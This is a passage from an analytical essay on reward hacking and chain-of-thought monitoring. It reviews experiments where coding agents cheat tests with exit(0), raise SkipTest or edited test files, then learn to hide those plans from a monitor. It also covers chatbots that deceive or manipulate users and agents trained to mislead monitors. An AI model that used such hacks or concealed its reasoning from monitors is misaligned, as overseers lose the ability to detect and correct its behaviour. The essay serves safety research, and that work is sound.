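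Williams and colleagues also asked a chatbot from the therapy setting to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. It had not done this during training, so neither user ratings nor a filter had acted on its reasoning, but the reasoning had still changed along with the replies. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. It often included open proposals to manipulate the user for the user's own benefit, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without any such excuse. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and caution that the text may not reflect how the model reached its decision. These observations come from reading examples and give no rates. They show that a monitor can encounter reasoning that describes harmful behaviour as helpful even when training has put no pressure on the chain of thought.

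### Advice rated before the outcome is known

Later work again included real people. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could see a full table of product features, while the customer knew only what the assistant disclosed. A language model played the customer during training. When this simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, its satisfaction rose during training, but the true value of its purchases fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant assured a customer who needed an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when neither did.

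Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two assistants. The first was trained on immediate feedback, and the second on feedback given after a simulation of how the purchase turned out. On a five-point scale, people initially rated them almost the same, at 3.74 and 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the first assistant's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The average true value was −0.16 for the first assistant, which is worse than the 0 assigned to buying nothing, and 0.43 for the second.

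In this study, raters who could not see the outcome overrated the work. The result barely fits the definition of deceptive inflation, because the two initial ratings were too close to tell apart. The human study also had no untrained assistant for comparison, so the evidence that training made the advice worse comes from the simulated customers.

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), models trained to win over simulated audiences in three tasks, including sales, performed slightly better and became much more deceptive. The sales model's product descriptions also made real people more likely to buy. This supports using simulated customers as stand-ins for real ones, but it doesn't establish that the false claims persuaded the real buyers.

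The theory assumes that the policy knows the full state, which isn't always true. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares cases in which a model had been told that a feature was absent with cases in which it had no information about the feature. Before training on human feedback, Llama-3-8B claimed that the feature was present 11.8% of the time when told it was absent and 20.9% of the time when it had no information. Training increased both rates, the second significantly more. When the model has no information, its claim is unsupported and there is no hidden knowledge for a monitor to discover.

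Li and colleagues used no rater and rewarded agents only for outcomes. In a search task, the agents had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. Three models used it in fewer than 1% of episodes before training and in at least 99.7% afterwards. They presented the result as an ordinary search in only 5–15% of episodes. The reward did not depend on how they found the answer, so hiding the tool use was usually unnecessary. In a role-playing task, the deception rate rose from 88% to 93% after training for one model and fell for the other two, in one case from 69% to 31%. These figures do not support Li and colleagues' statement that training drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks.

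### Why overjustification is hard to find

None of these experiments contains a clear case of overjustification. In Wen and colleagues' second reading run, underestimation fell by about a point and accuracy also fell slightly, but with 250 questions, changes that small could easily be chance. An earlier experiment that they cite is a closer match. Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a model on upvotes from a question-and-answer website and got longer, worse answers. The extra length resembles the verbose log in the theory's NumPy example, but it would count as overjustification only if it also made readers less likely to underrate good answers.

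These experiments measure true value in a way that makes overjustification hard to detect. A program that passes every test counts as fully correct, however much unwanted output it prints. The score doesn't include the burden on the reader, so a model could take up much of the reader's time with reassurance and appear only to have become more convincing.

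## What happened when a chain-of-thought monitor was put into the reward

Wen and colleagues' raters were people with ten minutes to test a program. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues that OpenAI published in March 2025, describes experiments in which a language model did the checking by reading an agent's chain of thought. The first experiment measured how much cheating the monitor caught when its verdicts had no effect on training. In the second, the verdicts became part of the reward. The experiments date from the generation of OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which newer models have long overtaken. They were the first demonstration of an effect, but they don't show how common that effect is in current models.

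### What the monitor caught before it counted

In the first experiment, GPT-4o monitored the training of a frontier reasoning model that discovered two widespread hacks. Zvi Mowshowitz names them as `exit(0)` and `raise SkipTest` in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, his commentary on the paper. The first ends the program early with the code that normally signals success, so the remaining tests never run. The second raises the exception that Python's test framework uses to mark a test as skipped.

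Baker and colleagues found that a monitor that read both the agent's reasoning and its actions caught 95% of these hacks, while one that read only the actions caught 60%. Mowshowitz wonders why the action-only monitor didn't do better, since both hacks are visible in the code. One likely reason is that honest programmers also exit early and skip tests, while the agent's chain of thought sometimes contained the words "Let's hack".

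Some of the paper's other examples were more elaborate. In one, the agent decompiled program files that contained the solution and had accidentally been left in the environment. In another, without access to the tests, it wrote code that would search the repository for the test file at runtime and find the value the test expected. OpenAI expects the advantage of reading the chain of thought to grow as agents' actions become more complex.

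The 95% recall doesn't measure how many honest episodes the monitor flagged by mistake. Precision, the share of flagged episodes that contain cheating, is the usual measure for this, but it is hard to interpret in a run like this one. The recall figure covers two known hacks. If the monitor flags an episode that contains neither, it may have made a mistake or found a third hack, and somebody has to read the episode to find out.

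Precision also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of cheating episodes and 5% of honest ones. Its precision is 95% if half of all episodes are cheats, but only 16% if one in a hundred is. In OpenAI's run the hacking rate rose sharply twice and collapsed after each repair, so a precision figure from one stage of training would not apply to another.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper also from OpenAI, likewise found that monitoring the chain of thought was more effective than monitoring actions alone in practical settings.

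### The changed reward

For the second experiment, OpenAI used a more artificial setting and an agent that was not a frontier model. The agent again had to make the tests in a code repository pass. OpenAI instructed it not to edit the tests but did not prevent it from doing so. Because the researchers knew what form this cheating would take, they could label it without the monitor. They used the label to measure the results but did not include it in the reward.

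In the baseline run, the agent earned its reward when the tests passed. In the other run, the tests had to pass and the monitor had to raise no flag. The monitor now read only the chain of thought, because OpenAI wanted to study the effect of supervising the reasoning in isolation. If the monitor flags every plan to cheat that the agent writes down, and nothing else, the rewards are as follows:

| What the agent does | Baseline reward | Reward with the monitor |
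|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | 1 | 1 |
| Edits the tests and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | 0 | 0 |

An agent that has been cheating openly can regain its reward by solving the task, or by continuing to cheat while leaving the plan out of its chain of thought. Both earn the same reward, and on a hard task the second is much easier to carry out. Mowshowitz argues that fooling the monitor is the best strategy under this reward but is harder to discover, so training first moves the agent towards avoiding the hack and only later, under more pressure, towards hiding it.

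The table also shows that an agent caught cheating gets no less reward than an honest agent that fails. On a task that the agent can solve 5% of the time, cheating therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of escaping the monitor is above 5%. If a flagged attempt instead received a reward of −1, cheating with a 10% chance of escape would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the honest attempt would be the better choice. Such a penalty might have ended the cheating before the agent found a way to avoid the flag. It would also have increased the reward an honest agent loses to each false alarm.

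### More honest work, less cheating, and a blind monitor

OpenAI reported the results as training curves. The agent trained against the monitor produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent and cheated less, though still at a fairly high rate. The monitor flagged almost none of the remaining cheating, so its recall was close to zero.

The first two results are easy to forget because the paper became known for the third. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, predicted this kind of mixture in a 2022 passage that Mowshowitz quotes. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz also points out that the share of genuine solutions declined later in training, both with and without the monitor. He attributes this to the reward, because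 cheating was still the best available way to earn it.

One published transcript shows an example of hidden cheating. A test checked that a value was 0, and the agent had to find out why the program produced something else. The agent began its chain of thought with "Nothing problematic here", went through several possible causes in clipped and sometimes odd phrases, and ended by proposing either to correct the program or to adapt the test to the program's behaviour. It then replaced the check with a statement that does nothing and added a comment that the value might be 0 or 1.

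The chain of thought mentions changing the test, but in terms that an honest programmer might also use when a test is out of date. In the baseline run, the agent that skipped every test was far more open about its plan. The code change in the hidden case makes the cheating obvious, but this monitor had no access to the code.

A developer who had only the monitor would have misread this run. Suppose cheating falls from 60% of episodes to 30%, while the monitor's recall falls from 95% to 2%. The share of episodes with correctly flagged cheating then falls from 57% to under 1%, so cheating appears to be nearly gone when it has only halved. OpenAI could see that cheating continued because it had an independent label for a simple hack. It warns that in practice it will be hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent, which was one of its reasons for advising developers against strong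 optimization of the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues later built evaluations that could recognize obfuscation in simple models that researchers had deliberately trained to obfuscate. These evaluations are some help to developers who have no independent label, although a model trained to hide its reasoning may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so during ordinary training.

### Rejecting flagged attempts instead

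Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor only after training. They had the baseline agent, which was trained only on test results, attempt a task several times, and they discarded the attempts that the monitor flagged. This takes more computation each time someone uses the agent, but the monitor's verdicts are not used in training, so the agent cannot learn to avoid being flagged.

Early in training, according to the paper, putting the monitor into the reward produced a more capable agent without increasing reward hacking. Later, though, that agent began to cheat without triggering the monitor. The baseline agent, trained without the monitor in its reward, had no reason to hide its plans, so the monitor could still recognize most of its cheating. Using the monitor to filter the baseline agent's attempts seems to have produced more genuine solutions for a while, provided the number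 of attempts was well chosen, but it no longer helped much late in training.

This is probably because a filter can only choose among the attempts that the agent makes, and by then the baseline agent was cheating most of the time. For example, a monitor might catch 95% of cheating and never flag honest work. If 10% of attempts are honest and the rest are cheats, a set of 30 contains at least one honest solution 96% of the time, and about 31% of the attempts that get through the filter are cheats. If only 1% are honest, a set of 30 contains at least one honest solution about 26% of the time, and 83% of the attempts that get past the same monitor are cheats.

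So neither use of the monitor consistently produced more genuine solutions. The better choice depends on how long the agent has trained and how many attempts the developer can make, and both would have to be settled again for a new set of tasks.

### How much the set-up matters

The hack in this experiment was editing a test, which takes no long calculation, so the agent lost nothing by leaving the plan out of its chain of thought. An agent that had to work through a hack in writing to carry it out would have to choose between cheating and staying unflagged. Difficult hacks are also rare at first. An agent has to cheat successfully many times before training can favour the attempts with less revealing text, and if the monitor penalizes the first few attempts, the agent may give up the hack before it learns to hide it.

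Even more important, the monitor had access only to the chain of thought, not the agent's actions. OpenAI states that this is the only reason the agent could hack in this way. A monitor that also had access to the code changes would presumably have caught nearly every edited test. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often hidden cheating arises in commercial training, where a developer would normally give the monitor the whole transcript.

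A monitor that reads the full transcript may still be unsafe to train against. Some cheating is hard to recognize from the code alone, so the monitor needs evidence from the chain of thought. If training removes that evidence, a monitor that reads both can in effect use only the actions. In OpenAI's first experiment, a monitor limited to the actions caught 60% of the instances of two fairly crude hacks. OpenAI did not run the experiment that would settle the question, which is to train against a monitor that reads everything when the hacks are hard to see in the code.

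The measure of cheating is a lower bound, because a label designed for known cheats can miss others. If the agent under pressure switched to tricks the label didn't cover, the fall in cheating is smaller than it looks, and some apparently genuine solutions may not be genuine. The monitor's near-zero recall is less open to this doubt, since it rests on cheating that the researchers identified and the monitor missed.

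### The same experiment with open models

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ran a smaller version of the experiment on open-weight models. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote short Python programs. It saw two of the three tests for each task and earned its reward by passing those two. A program that passed them but failed the hidden third test counted as a hack. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers briefly trained the agent on examples of hacked solutions so that it would try both hacks and genuine solutions. The monitor, another copy of the same model, read the task and the chain of thought but not the program.

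The results were much like OpenAI's. The agent hacked less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to evade the monitor and returned to hacking. These results are averages over three runs, and the researchers report similar results on the Python tasks for three other models, including a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model. Unlike OpenAI's agent, the agent in this replication had first been taught to cheat. The replication therefore confirms that a penalty can lead an agent to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect, but not that an agent would discover cheating by itself.

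Anwar and colleagues also used two settings without programming tests. In one, the agent solved difficult mathematics problems, and the checker accepted any negative number as a correct answer. In the other, the agent translated theorems into the formal language Lean, and the checker accepted any statement that compiled, however empty. Hacking increased more slowly with the monitor in the reward than without it. The monitor's accuracy fell when the agent trained on the task reward alone, and it fell further when the monitor was in the reward.

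The agents' text remained readable. When GPT-5.4-mini rated the final chains of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility, the average was above 3.9 in all three settings, with or without the monitor in the reward. It also rated coverage, or how completely the reasoning accounts for the final answer. With the monitor in the reward, coverage rose from 0.8 to 1.7 on the Python tasks and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics, while the monitor's accuracy fell. GPT-5.4-mini may have rated reasoning as complete when it was only plausible. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI distinguishes failures of faithfulness, where the relevant information is missing from the text, from failures of legibility, where the information is there but the monitor can't understand it. The high legibility scores suggest that these agents' failures were mostly failures of faithfulness.

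A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), gives exact figures for one agent that had learned to evade the monitor on the Python tasks. It hacked in 86.3% of its attempts and passed all the tests in 11.2%. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flag was weak evidence of honest work. The monitor's precision still works out at about 75%, because most attempts were hacks. Calling every attempt a hack would have given a precision of 86%. The researchers chose this agent because it hacked often and concealed it well, so it shows how far concealment can go but is a poor guide to the average run.

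In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues also rewarded an agent for misleading the monitor. The agent had to solve simple equations while the monitor predicted from the chain of thought whether the answer would be right, and the agent earned a reward when the monitor predicted a wrong answer. A model with 3 billion parameters got the monitor to do this for almost all of its chains of thought, but its own accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because it had learned to leave out written steps that it needed. A 7-billion-parameter version fooled the monitor almost completely without a comparable loss of accuracy. When the researchers instructed the monitor to allow for missing steps, the larger model took much longer to learn to fool it, but eventually did so in 90% of cases.

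## The monitor described in the terms of the theory

OpenAI's agent kept its plan out of the text the monitor read, much as the agent in the theory's main example keeps a failed installation out of the user's log. But Lang and colleagues wrote about human evaluators, and Baker and colleagues do not cite their theory. Li and colleagues cite both papers, but they treat a chain-of-thought monitor as a way to give the evaluator missing information, not as an evaluator that itself lacks information. The translation below is therefore an interpretation of these papers, not a result from any of them.

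### The terms side by side

The policy is the coding agent, and an episode is one attempt at a task. The other terms correspond as follows:

| In the theory | In OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|
| State | The whole transcript so far, plus the code and the test files |
| Observation | The chain of thought, for the monitor; the test results, for the test program |
| Belief B | Whatever in the monitor's weights and prompt turns a chain of thought into a verdict |
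| True return G | 1 for a genuine solution, 0 for anything else |
| Apparent return G_obs | 1 if the tests pass and the monitor raises no flag, otherwise 0 |
| Average overestimation E+ | The share of episodes in which a cheat passes the tests without a flag |
| Average underestimation E− | The share of episodes in which the monitor flags a genuine solution |

The researchers could only approximate G. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the tests as the agent had left them but failed at least one test after they undid the agent's changes. A program that hard-coded the expected outputs would count as genuine by this measure, although its true return is 0.

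The errors follow from a monitor's recall and false positive rate. If h is the share of episodes in which a cheat passes the tests, and g is the share with a genuine solution, then

E+ = h · (1 − recall) and E− = g · (false positive rate),

where recall refers to cheats that pass and the false positive rate to genuine solutions. For the evasive agent in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, E+ was about 0.85 and E− about 0.003, if the monitor flagged genuine solutions as rarely as it flagged other attempts without a hack. The agent's apparent value was then 0.96 and its true value 0.11.

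The belief is the part of the theory that fits a monitor least closely. In the theory, B gives a probability to every sequence of states, whereas a monitor only has to produce a verdict. Separating the observation from the belief is still useful, because researchers can change one and hold the other constant. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues gave the same model, with the same prompt, either the agent's actions alone or the actions together with the chain of thought. Adding the chain of thought raised recall from 40% to 93% for the hack that ended the program early, and from 80% to 97% for the hack that skipped tests. The change in observation produced this gain. When they used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the monitor, they changed the belief instead, and the monitor caught far less.

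Baker and colleagues' distinction between faithfulness and legibility also fits the theory. When a chain of thought is unfaithful, the fault is in the observation, because cheating and honest work can lead to the same text. When it is illegible, the fault is in the monitor's belief, as when the text is in French and the monitor understands only English. Anwar and colleagues discuss another failure of legibility, in which an agent encodes its reasoning so that it can still use the text but the monitor can't. If another monitor succeeds where the first one failed, the information was in the text, but if every monitor tried fails, the cause remains uncertain because a better one might still succeed.

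The theory assumes that the evaluator's belief never changes, which fits this monitor better than it fits human raters, who may grow suspicious. OpenAI did not update its monitor, a prompted GPT-4o, during the run. The monitor's recall on the baseline agent still climbed to nearly 100%, because the agent became more open about its cheating. A fixed evaluator's average errors can therefore change a great deal as the agent's behavior changes.

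### A proof without a human evaluator

The last step of Theorem 4.5 needs only the true return and the score for each episode, not the belief, preferences or human judgement. In Li and colleagues' version, the observed reward can be any function of what the evaluator sees.

Even that is more than the proof requires. Suppose a developer rewards programs for their length, and training produces a policy that writes long, bad programs instead of short, good ones. This policy has a higher score and a lower true value than the one that writes good programs, so it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, even though the developer saw everything and only chose a bad measure. The same conclusion holds for any scoring function that differs from true value, including a monitor, so we learn very little about monitors from it.

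Which of the two names a failure gets also depends on the scale of the score. If a developer adds 10 points to every reward, training still favours the same policies. But every episode now scores far above its true value, so E− is zero for every policy, and every failure of this kind counts as deceptive inflation. If the developer subtracts 10 points instead, every failure counts as overjustification. The problem doesn't arise in the original theory, because an evaluator who estimates the true return uses the same scale as that return. It doesn't arise in OpenAI's experiment either, provided that a genuine solution is worth 1 and everything else 0. But a developer who gives flagged attempts a reward of −1 would have to give cheating a true value of −1 as well. Otherwise a correctly flagged cheat would count as work that the monitor had underestimated.

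### Episodes that earn the same score

The evaluator must give the same score to episodes it can't tell apart, however different they really are. For example, a genuine solution and an edited test with innocent reasoning both appear to it as "tests passed, no flag", so both earn 1. Because the scores are equal, training favours whichever the agent can produce more reliably.

An evaluator with a partial view can also discourage good work. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so both get a low score and standard reward learning picks a mediocre action instead. A programmer sometimes has a good reason to change a test, for instance when it checks for behaviour the program should no longer have. If a monitor treats every plan to change a test as cheating, the agent loses reward for saying that it will make a legitimate correction. It can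 then either leave the outdated test alone or correct it without saying so.

The total error of a monitor depends on the policy, which changes during training, but before training a developer can look for pairs of good and bad episodes that would get the same verdict. Such pairs are easy to find for OpenAI's second monitor because it never saw the code. They are harder to find for a monitor that reads everything, and the bad episode in each pair may also be harder for the agent to produce.

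### A numerical example

Suppose an agent can approach its tasks in four ways. All the numbers here are hypothetical.

Honest work succeeds 40% of the time, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the successes. The agent can avoid these false alarms by explaining every step at length, but the extra writing lowers its success rate to 39%. Hacks have no true value, but an openly reasoned hack passes the tests 90% of the time, and the monitor flags 95% of these passes. A silent hack, with no plan in the chain of thought, passes with probability s, and the monitor never flags it.

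| Approach | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Over-explained honest work | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Openly reasoned hack | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Silent hack | 0 | s | s | 0 |

If s is 0.7, the silent hack wins. Compared with honest work, it raises the apparent value from 0.38 to 0.7 and the overestimation from 0 to 0.7, which is deceptive inflation. It is also overjustification, as in the NumPy example with a trusting evaluator, because E− falls along with the true value.

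If s is 0.2, over-explained honest work scores highest. It lowers E− from 0.02 to 0 but also lowers true value by 0.01, which is overjustification in the ordinary sense.

Ordinary honest work is the best policy, but it does not earn the most at any value of s. The agent gains by over-explaining whenever the false positive rate is above 2.5%, the rate at which false alarms lower its score as much as the extra writing does. A difference of 0.01 might be too small to affect a real training run. With a false positive rate of 20%, however, honest work would earn only 0.32, and the pressure to write for the monitor would be much stronger.

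Open hacking stops being the best of the first three approaches once the monitor catches more than about 57% of it. Raising recall on open hacks further, even to 100%, doesn't change which approach is best. That then depends on s, which a developer can't estimate by testing the monitor on an agent that still hacks openly.

The value of s depends on the hack. Changing a test to expect whatever the program returns requires little thought, so s should be close to the 90% success rate of the open version. Baker and colleagues expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without explicit reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that supports this expectation. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models have more difficulty evading monitors when the task requires them to compute in the chain of thought.

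But s will probably rise as models improve. Baker and colleagues point out that models without a chain of thought, such as GPT-4o, are already fairly capable, and that training can move some written reasoning into a model that answers directly. Larger models also do more computation per token, so they need fewer tokens to perform as well. With enough reinforcement learning, an agent might develop a language that the monitor can't read, and could then reason through a complex hack in writing without the monitor flagging it.

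In practice, s also differs between tasks. Suppose it is 0.7 on half of them and 0.2 on the other half, and that the agent can tell the halves apart. Training on the tests alone would lead to open hacking everywhere, with no genuine solutions and cheats passing in 90% of episodes. Training on the tests and the monitor would lead to silent hacks on the first half and over-explained honest work on the second. Overall, genuine solutions would rise from 0 to 19.5%, cheats that pass would fall from 90% to 35%, and the monitor's recall would drop from 95% to zero. OpenAI's results had the same pattern, with more honest work, less cheating and a monitor that missed the remaining cheating. Differences between tasks would be enough to produce this pattern, though the example doesn't prove that they caused it in OpenAI's case.

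### An agent that writes what the monitor reads

A chain of thought comes close to being the agent's report on its own work, a case that Lang and colleagues leave out.

Including all the text written so far in the state fixes the formal problem. Every new word then changes the state, and the monitor observes the part of the state that contains the chain of thought. The log in the CUDA example already works this way. The theorem then applies to the monitor without modification.

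The repair doesn't make the two kinds of observation equally reliable, though. In the CUDA example, the agent can suppress an error message, but it can't produce a success message unless the installation succeeds. In its chain of thought, the agent can write almost anything about almost any action. It may even influence which of its words the monitor sees. When Anwar and colleagues rewarded an agent for making the monitor reject its reasoning, they also had to reward correct formatting. Otherwise, the agent could put its reasoning outside the markers that enclose the chain of thought, and the monitor would see an incomplete solution and reject it.

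A chain of thought also differs from a log in that the agent reads it back while working. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a task hard and writes that it will try to skip some tests. Having written this, the agent is more likely to hack than to attempt the genuine fix, because the hack is the more natural continuation. Penalizing the sentence can therefore make the hack less likely, whereas deleting a line from a log has no effect on the installation it describes. This is partly why s can be lower than 0.9 in the numerical example. Putting the text into the state therefore preserves the theorem but doesn't capture everything new about the monitor, since the agent can fake this evidence more easily than it could fake a log, and penalizing the evidence can also improve the agent's behaviour.

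### Two partial views and a direct score

The theory has a single evaluator, whereas OpenAI's reward combined two. The test program checked how the code behaved, the monitor read the reasoning, and neither saw the agent's changes to the test files. The two fit the theory if they are treated as a single evaluator whose observation consists of the test results and the chain of thought, and whose score is 1 only if both verdicts are favourable.

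The evaluator in the theory would consider all of the evidence together. A chain of thought that never reaches a solution may have an innocent explanation, and so may a passed test, but the two together are suspicious. A monitor that judges each separately can miss this, so its errors may be larger than they need to be given the available information.

Considering the evidence together doesn't help if good and bad work produce the same evidence. Suppose half of the attempts are honest and half are silent hacks with an s of 0.7. Only about 35% of the attempts that pass both checks are genuine. An evaluator who knew this would give each of them a score of 0.35 instead of 1. Honest work would then score 0.13 on average and the silent hack 0.25, so training would still favour the hack. The evaluator overrates the average attempt less, but it still can't reward honest work without also rewarding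 the hack.

OpenAI's agent also received its score directly, while the theory derives the score from comparisons between episodes. The experiment therefore doesn't need three of the theory's assumptions: a model of how people choose, unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations. If the monitor sometimes gives different verdicts on the same text, G_obs is the average score.

In the theory, the evaluator's score is an expected value, so the agent gains a little whenever its work looks a little less suspicious. A monitor that either flags or doesn't has a threshold instead. Suppose the tests pass, and the monitor raises a flag whenever it puts the probability of cheating above 50%. Text that lowers this probability from 55% to 45% raises the reward from 0 to 1, while the theory's evaluator would add only 0.1. Text that lowers it from 40% to 5% gains nothing, so the agent has no incentive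 to look more innocent than it needs to pass. The theorem still holds, but the pressure to look less suspicious is strongest in borderline cases.

### The choice of reference policy

The remaining mismatch is more serious. The theorem compares the trained policy with a truly optimal one, while OpenAI compared its penalized agent with an agent trained on the tests alone.

Lang and colleagues loosely describe a reference policy as the policy that would have resulted without some intervention. In their theorem, the intervention is the introduction of a partial view, whereas OpenAI's experiment added a monitor, which gave the evaluator more information than the tests did. The proof also requires the reference policy to be truly better than the trained one, but the baseline agent produced fewer genuine solutions than the penalized agent, so the theorem doesn't apply to this comparison.

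Redefining the state can't fix that. It is still possible to apply the definitions, but the answer depends on which evaluator scores the baseline agent. For the hypothetical agents with an s of 0.7 on half the tasks and 0.2 on the rest, the values are:

| Agent | J | E+ if the tests alone decide the score | E+ if the tests and the monitor decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tests alone | 0 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
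| Trained on the tests and the monitor | 0.195 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The penalized agent deceives less than the baseline when the evaluator uses only the tests, since overestimation falls from 0.90 to 0.35. When the evaluator also uses the monitor, overestimation rises from 0.045 to 0.35 and apparent value rises from 0.045 to 0.545. This counts as deceptive inflation relative to the baseline, even though the penalized agent's work is better, because the definition doesn't require any loss of true value.

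Which column matters depends on what the developer would do otherwise. If the developer would have no monitor, the column for the tests alone matters, and there training against the monitor is an improvement. The other column matters if the developer would keep the monitor but leave it out of the reward. The monitor would have caught 95% of the baseline agent's cheating, but it catches none of the cheating by the agent trained against it.

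The comparison also depends on how silent hacks are valued. So far, open and silent hacks have both had a true value of 0. But an open hack gives the developer a chance to find and repair the flaw, as OpenAI did in its frontier run, so a developer may reasonably consider a silent hack worse. The CUDA example includes a similar penalty, r, for hiding an error. If r is subtracted for every silent hack that passes, the penalized agent's true value is 0.195 − 0.35r. When r is above about 0.56, this agent is worse than the baseline agent, and the proof then applies to the comparison. Whether OpenAI's penalized agent was the better one therefore depends on how much a developer loses when cheating becomes invisible, as well as on the number of genuine solutions and cheats. Neither the theory nor the experiment gives a value for that loss.

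### Whether "deceptive" implies intent

Deceptive inflation doesn't require intent. Lang and colleagues follow Park and others in defining deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. They mention that Ward and others also require intention. When the evaluator is a monitor, the "false belief" is only a verdict that doesn't match what happened in the episode.

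Baker and colleagues use stronger language, writing that the agent learned to hide its intent. They also describe it as carrying out hacks that it did not explicitly reason about, which is a different claim. To hide an intent, the agent must have one, perhaps in its internal activations. An agent might instead edit tests out of a trained habit, without any plan that it could have written down. The reward would favour either kind of agent, because it depended only on the tests and the text. We can't tell from the chain of thought which kind this agent was, since the monitor would probably have flagged an open plan to fool it, and training would have made such plans rare.

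This causes trouble for monitors that define deception by intent, such as the chain-of-thought monitor in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025). Its prompt counts a model as deceptive only if the model's reasoning shows that it knowingly plans or chooses to mislead the user. The monitor has to treat confusion as a mistake and answer "inconclusive" if the evidence is insufficient. This standard is fair for a model whose reasoning has been under no training pressure. But if an agent were trained against this monitor, the monitor would classify a silent hack as honest or inconclusive, because training would have removed the evidence that the definition requires. The hack would still count as deceptive inflation under the theory's definition, provided that someone has an independent measure of true value.

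An agent can also mislead a monitor with statements about its intent. Li and colleagues give an example from a role-playing task in which earlier methods of reducing deception had failed. The agent admits what it did but presents a malicious act as an unintentional error. A monitor that looks for admissions would find one but still draw the wrong conclusion about the motive.

Intent still matters for predicting what an agent will do under a different monitor. An agent that aims to avoid detection would presumably look for the new monitor's weaknesses, even before any further training. An agent that has only learned to leave out certain phrases would probably keep doing so, and a monitor that also read the code would catch it. OpenAI's results are compatible with both explanations, and calling the policy deceptive in the theory's sense doesn't favour either.

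## Which monitor errors a model can learn to exploit

The agent could learn the silent hack in the numerical example because the monitor missed it every time. If the monitor had missed just as many hacks purely by chance, there would have been no reliably undetected hack to learn. The damage from training therefore depends on why a monitor makes mistakes. The evidence may be missing from what the monitor reads, the monitor may misread evidence that is there, or its verdicts may be noisy.

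### Missing evidence and misread evidence

Baker and colleagues count a chain of thought as faithful if it contains all the information relevant to the property being monitored. This definition is weaker than the usual one, which requires the text to represent the model's whole reasoning process. It also doesn't require the text to have caused the behaviour. An agent might decide internally to cheat and then write an accurate account of it, and a monitor could rely on that account.

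Baker and colleagues describe obfuscating texts as well as unfaithful and illegible ones. An obfuscating text steers the monitor towards the wrong verdict, so that it does worse than chance. In one of their examples, a model compares two job applicants, finds Sally better qualified than Tim, and recommends Tim because Sally is a woman. The model's text can be both faithful and obfuscating if it gives an innocent reason for choosing Tim on the surface and encodes the real one.

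A monitor can also understand a complete, readable text and still get the verdict wrong. Baker and colleagues show two hacks that GPT-4o missed in OpenAI's frontier run, even though its reports mentioned the behaviour. In one, the agent had also written some correct code, and the monitor accepted the whole solution. In the other, the monitor noted the skipped tests but excused them as covering only optional features. Baker and colleagues think that a stricter prompt or a majority vote over several readings would very likely help.

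### How much an ideal monitor could learn

Anwar and colleagues separate these cases mathematically. Let X be the task prompt, Z the chain of thought, O the output, and Y the property that the monitor looks for, here whether the output is a cheat, which depends only on X and O. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the chain of thought reduces uncertainty about Y for a reader who already knows the prompt. It is zero if the agent writes the same kinds of chain of thought whether or not it cheats.

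An ideal monitor knows how likely each output is after each chain of thought, and which outputs are cheats. Let δ be the accuracy it gains by reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X)).

When the mutual information is zero, the evidence is missing and even the ideal monitor gains nothing. Otherwise the bound is loose. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question can rise by at most 50 percentage points, from 50% to 100%, so the bound rules nothing out once the mutual information exceeds 0.125 nats, and the maximum for such a question is 0.69 nats.

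A chain of thought may say a great deal about the output without helping the monitor, because

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side is everything the text reveals about the output. The right side splits this into what the text reveals about cheating and what it reveals about the output's other features. If the left side is zero, the text can't reveal anything about cheating, so monitoring requires some link between reasoning and output. That link isn't enough, because the text may reveal only the other features. For example, if an agent always states whether its program will use a loop or recursion, and half of the programs of each kind are cheats, the statement describes the program but doesn't help a reader tell whether it cheats.

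This weakens one argument for optimism about monitoring. If an agent can't do a hard task without writing out its reasoning, the text must contain information about the output, but not necessarily about the property a developer cares about.

A chain of thought can contain information about cheating without making a monitor more accurate. Suppose an agent cheats in 95% of attempts with a short chain of thought and 85% of attempts with a long one, and both lengths are equally common. The monitor's best verdict is "cheat" for both lengths, so its accuracy is 90% whether or not it sees the chain of thought. A developer could still use the difference to decide which attempts to inspect first, so accuracy understates how useful the chain of thought is.

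### Two ways in which a real monitor falls short

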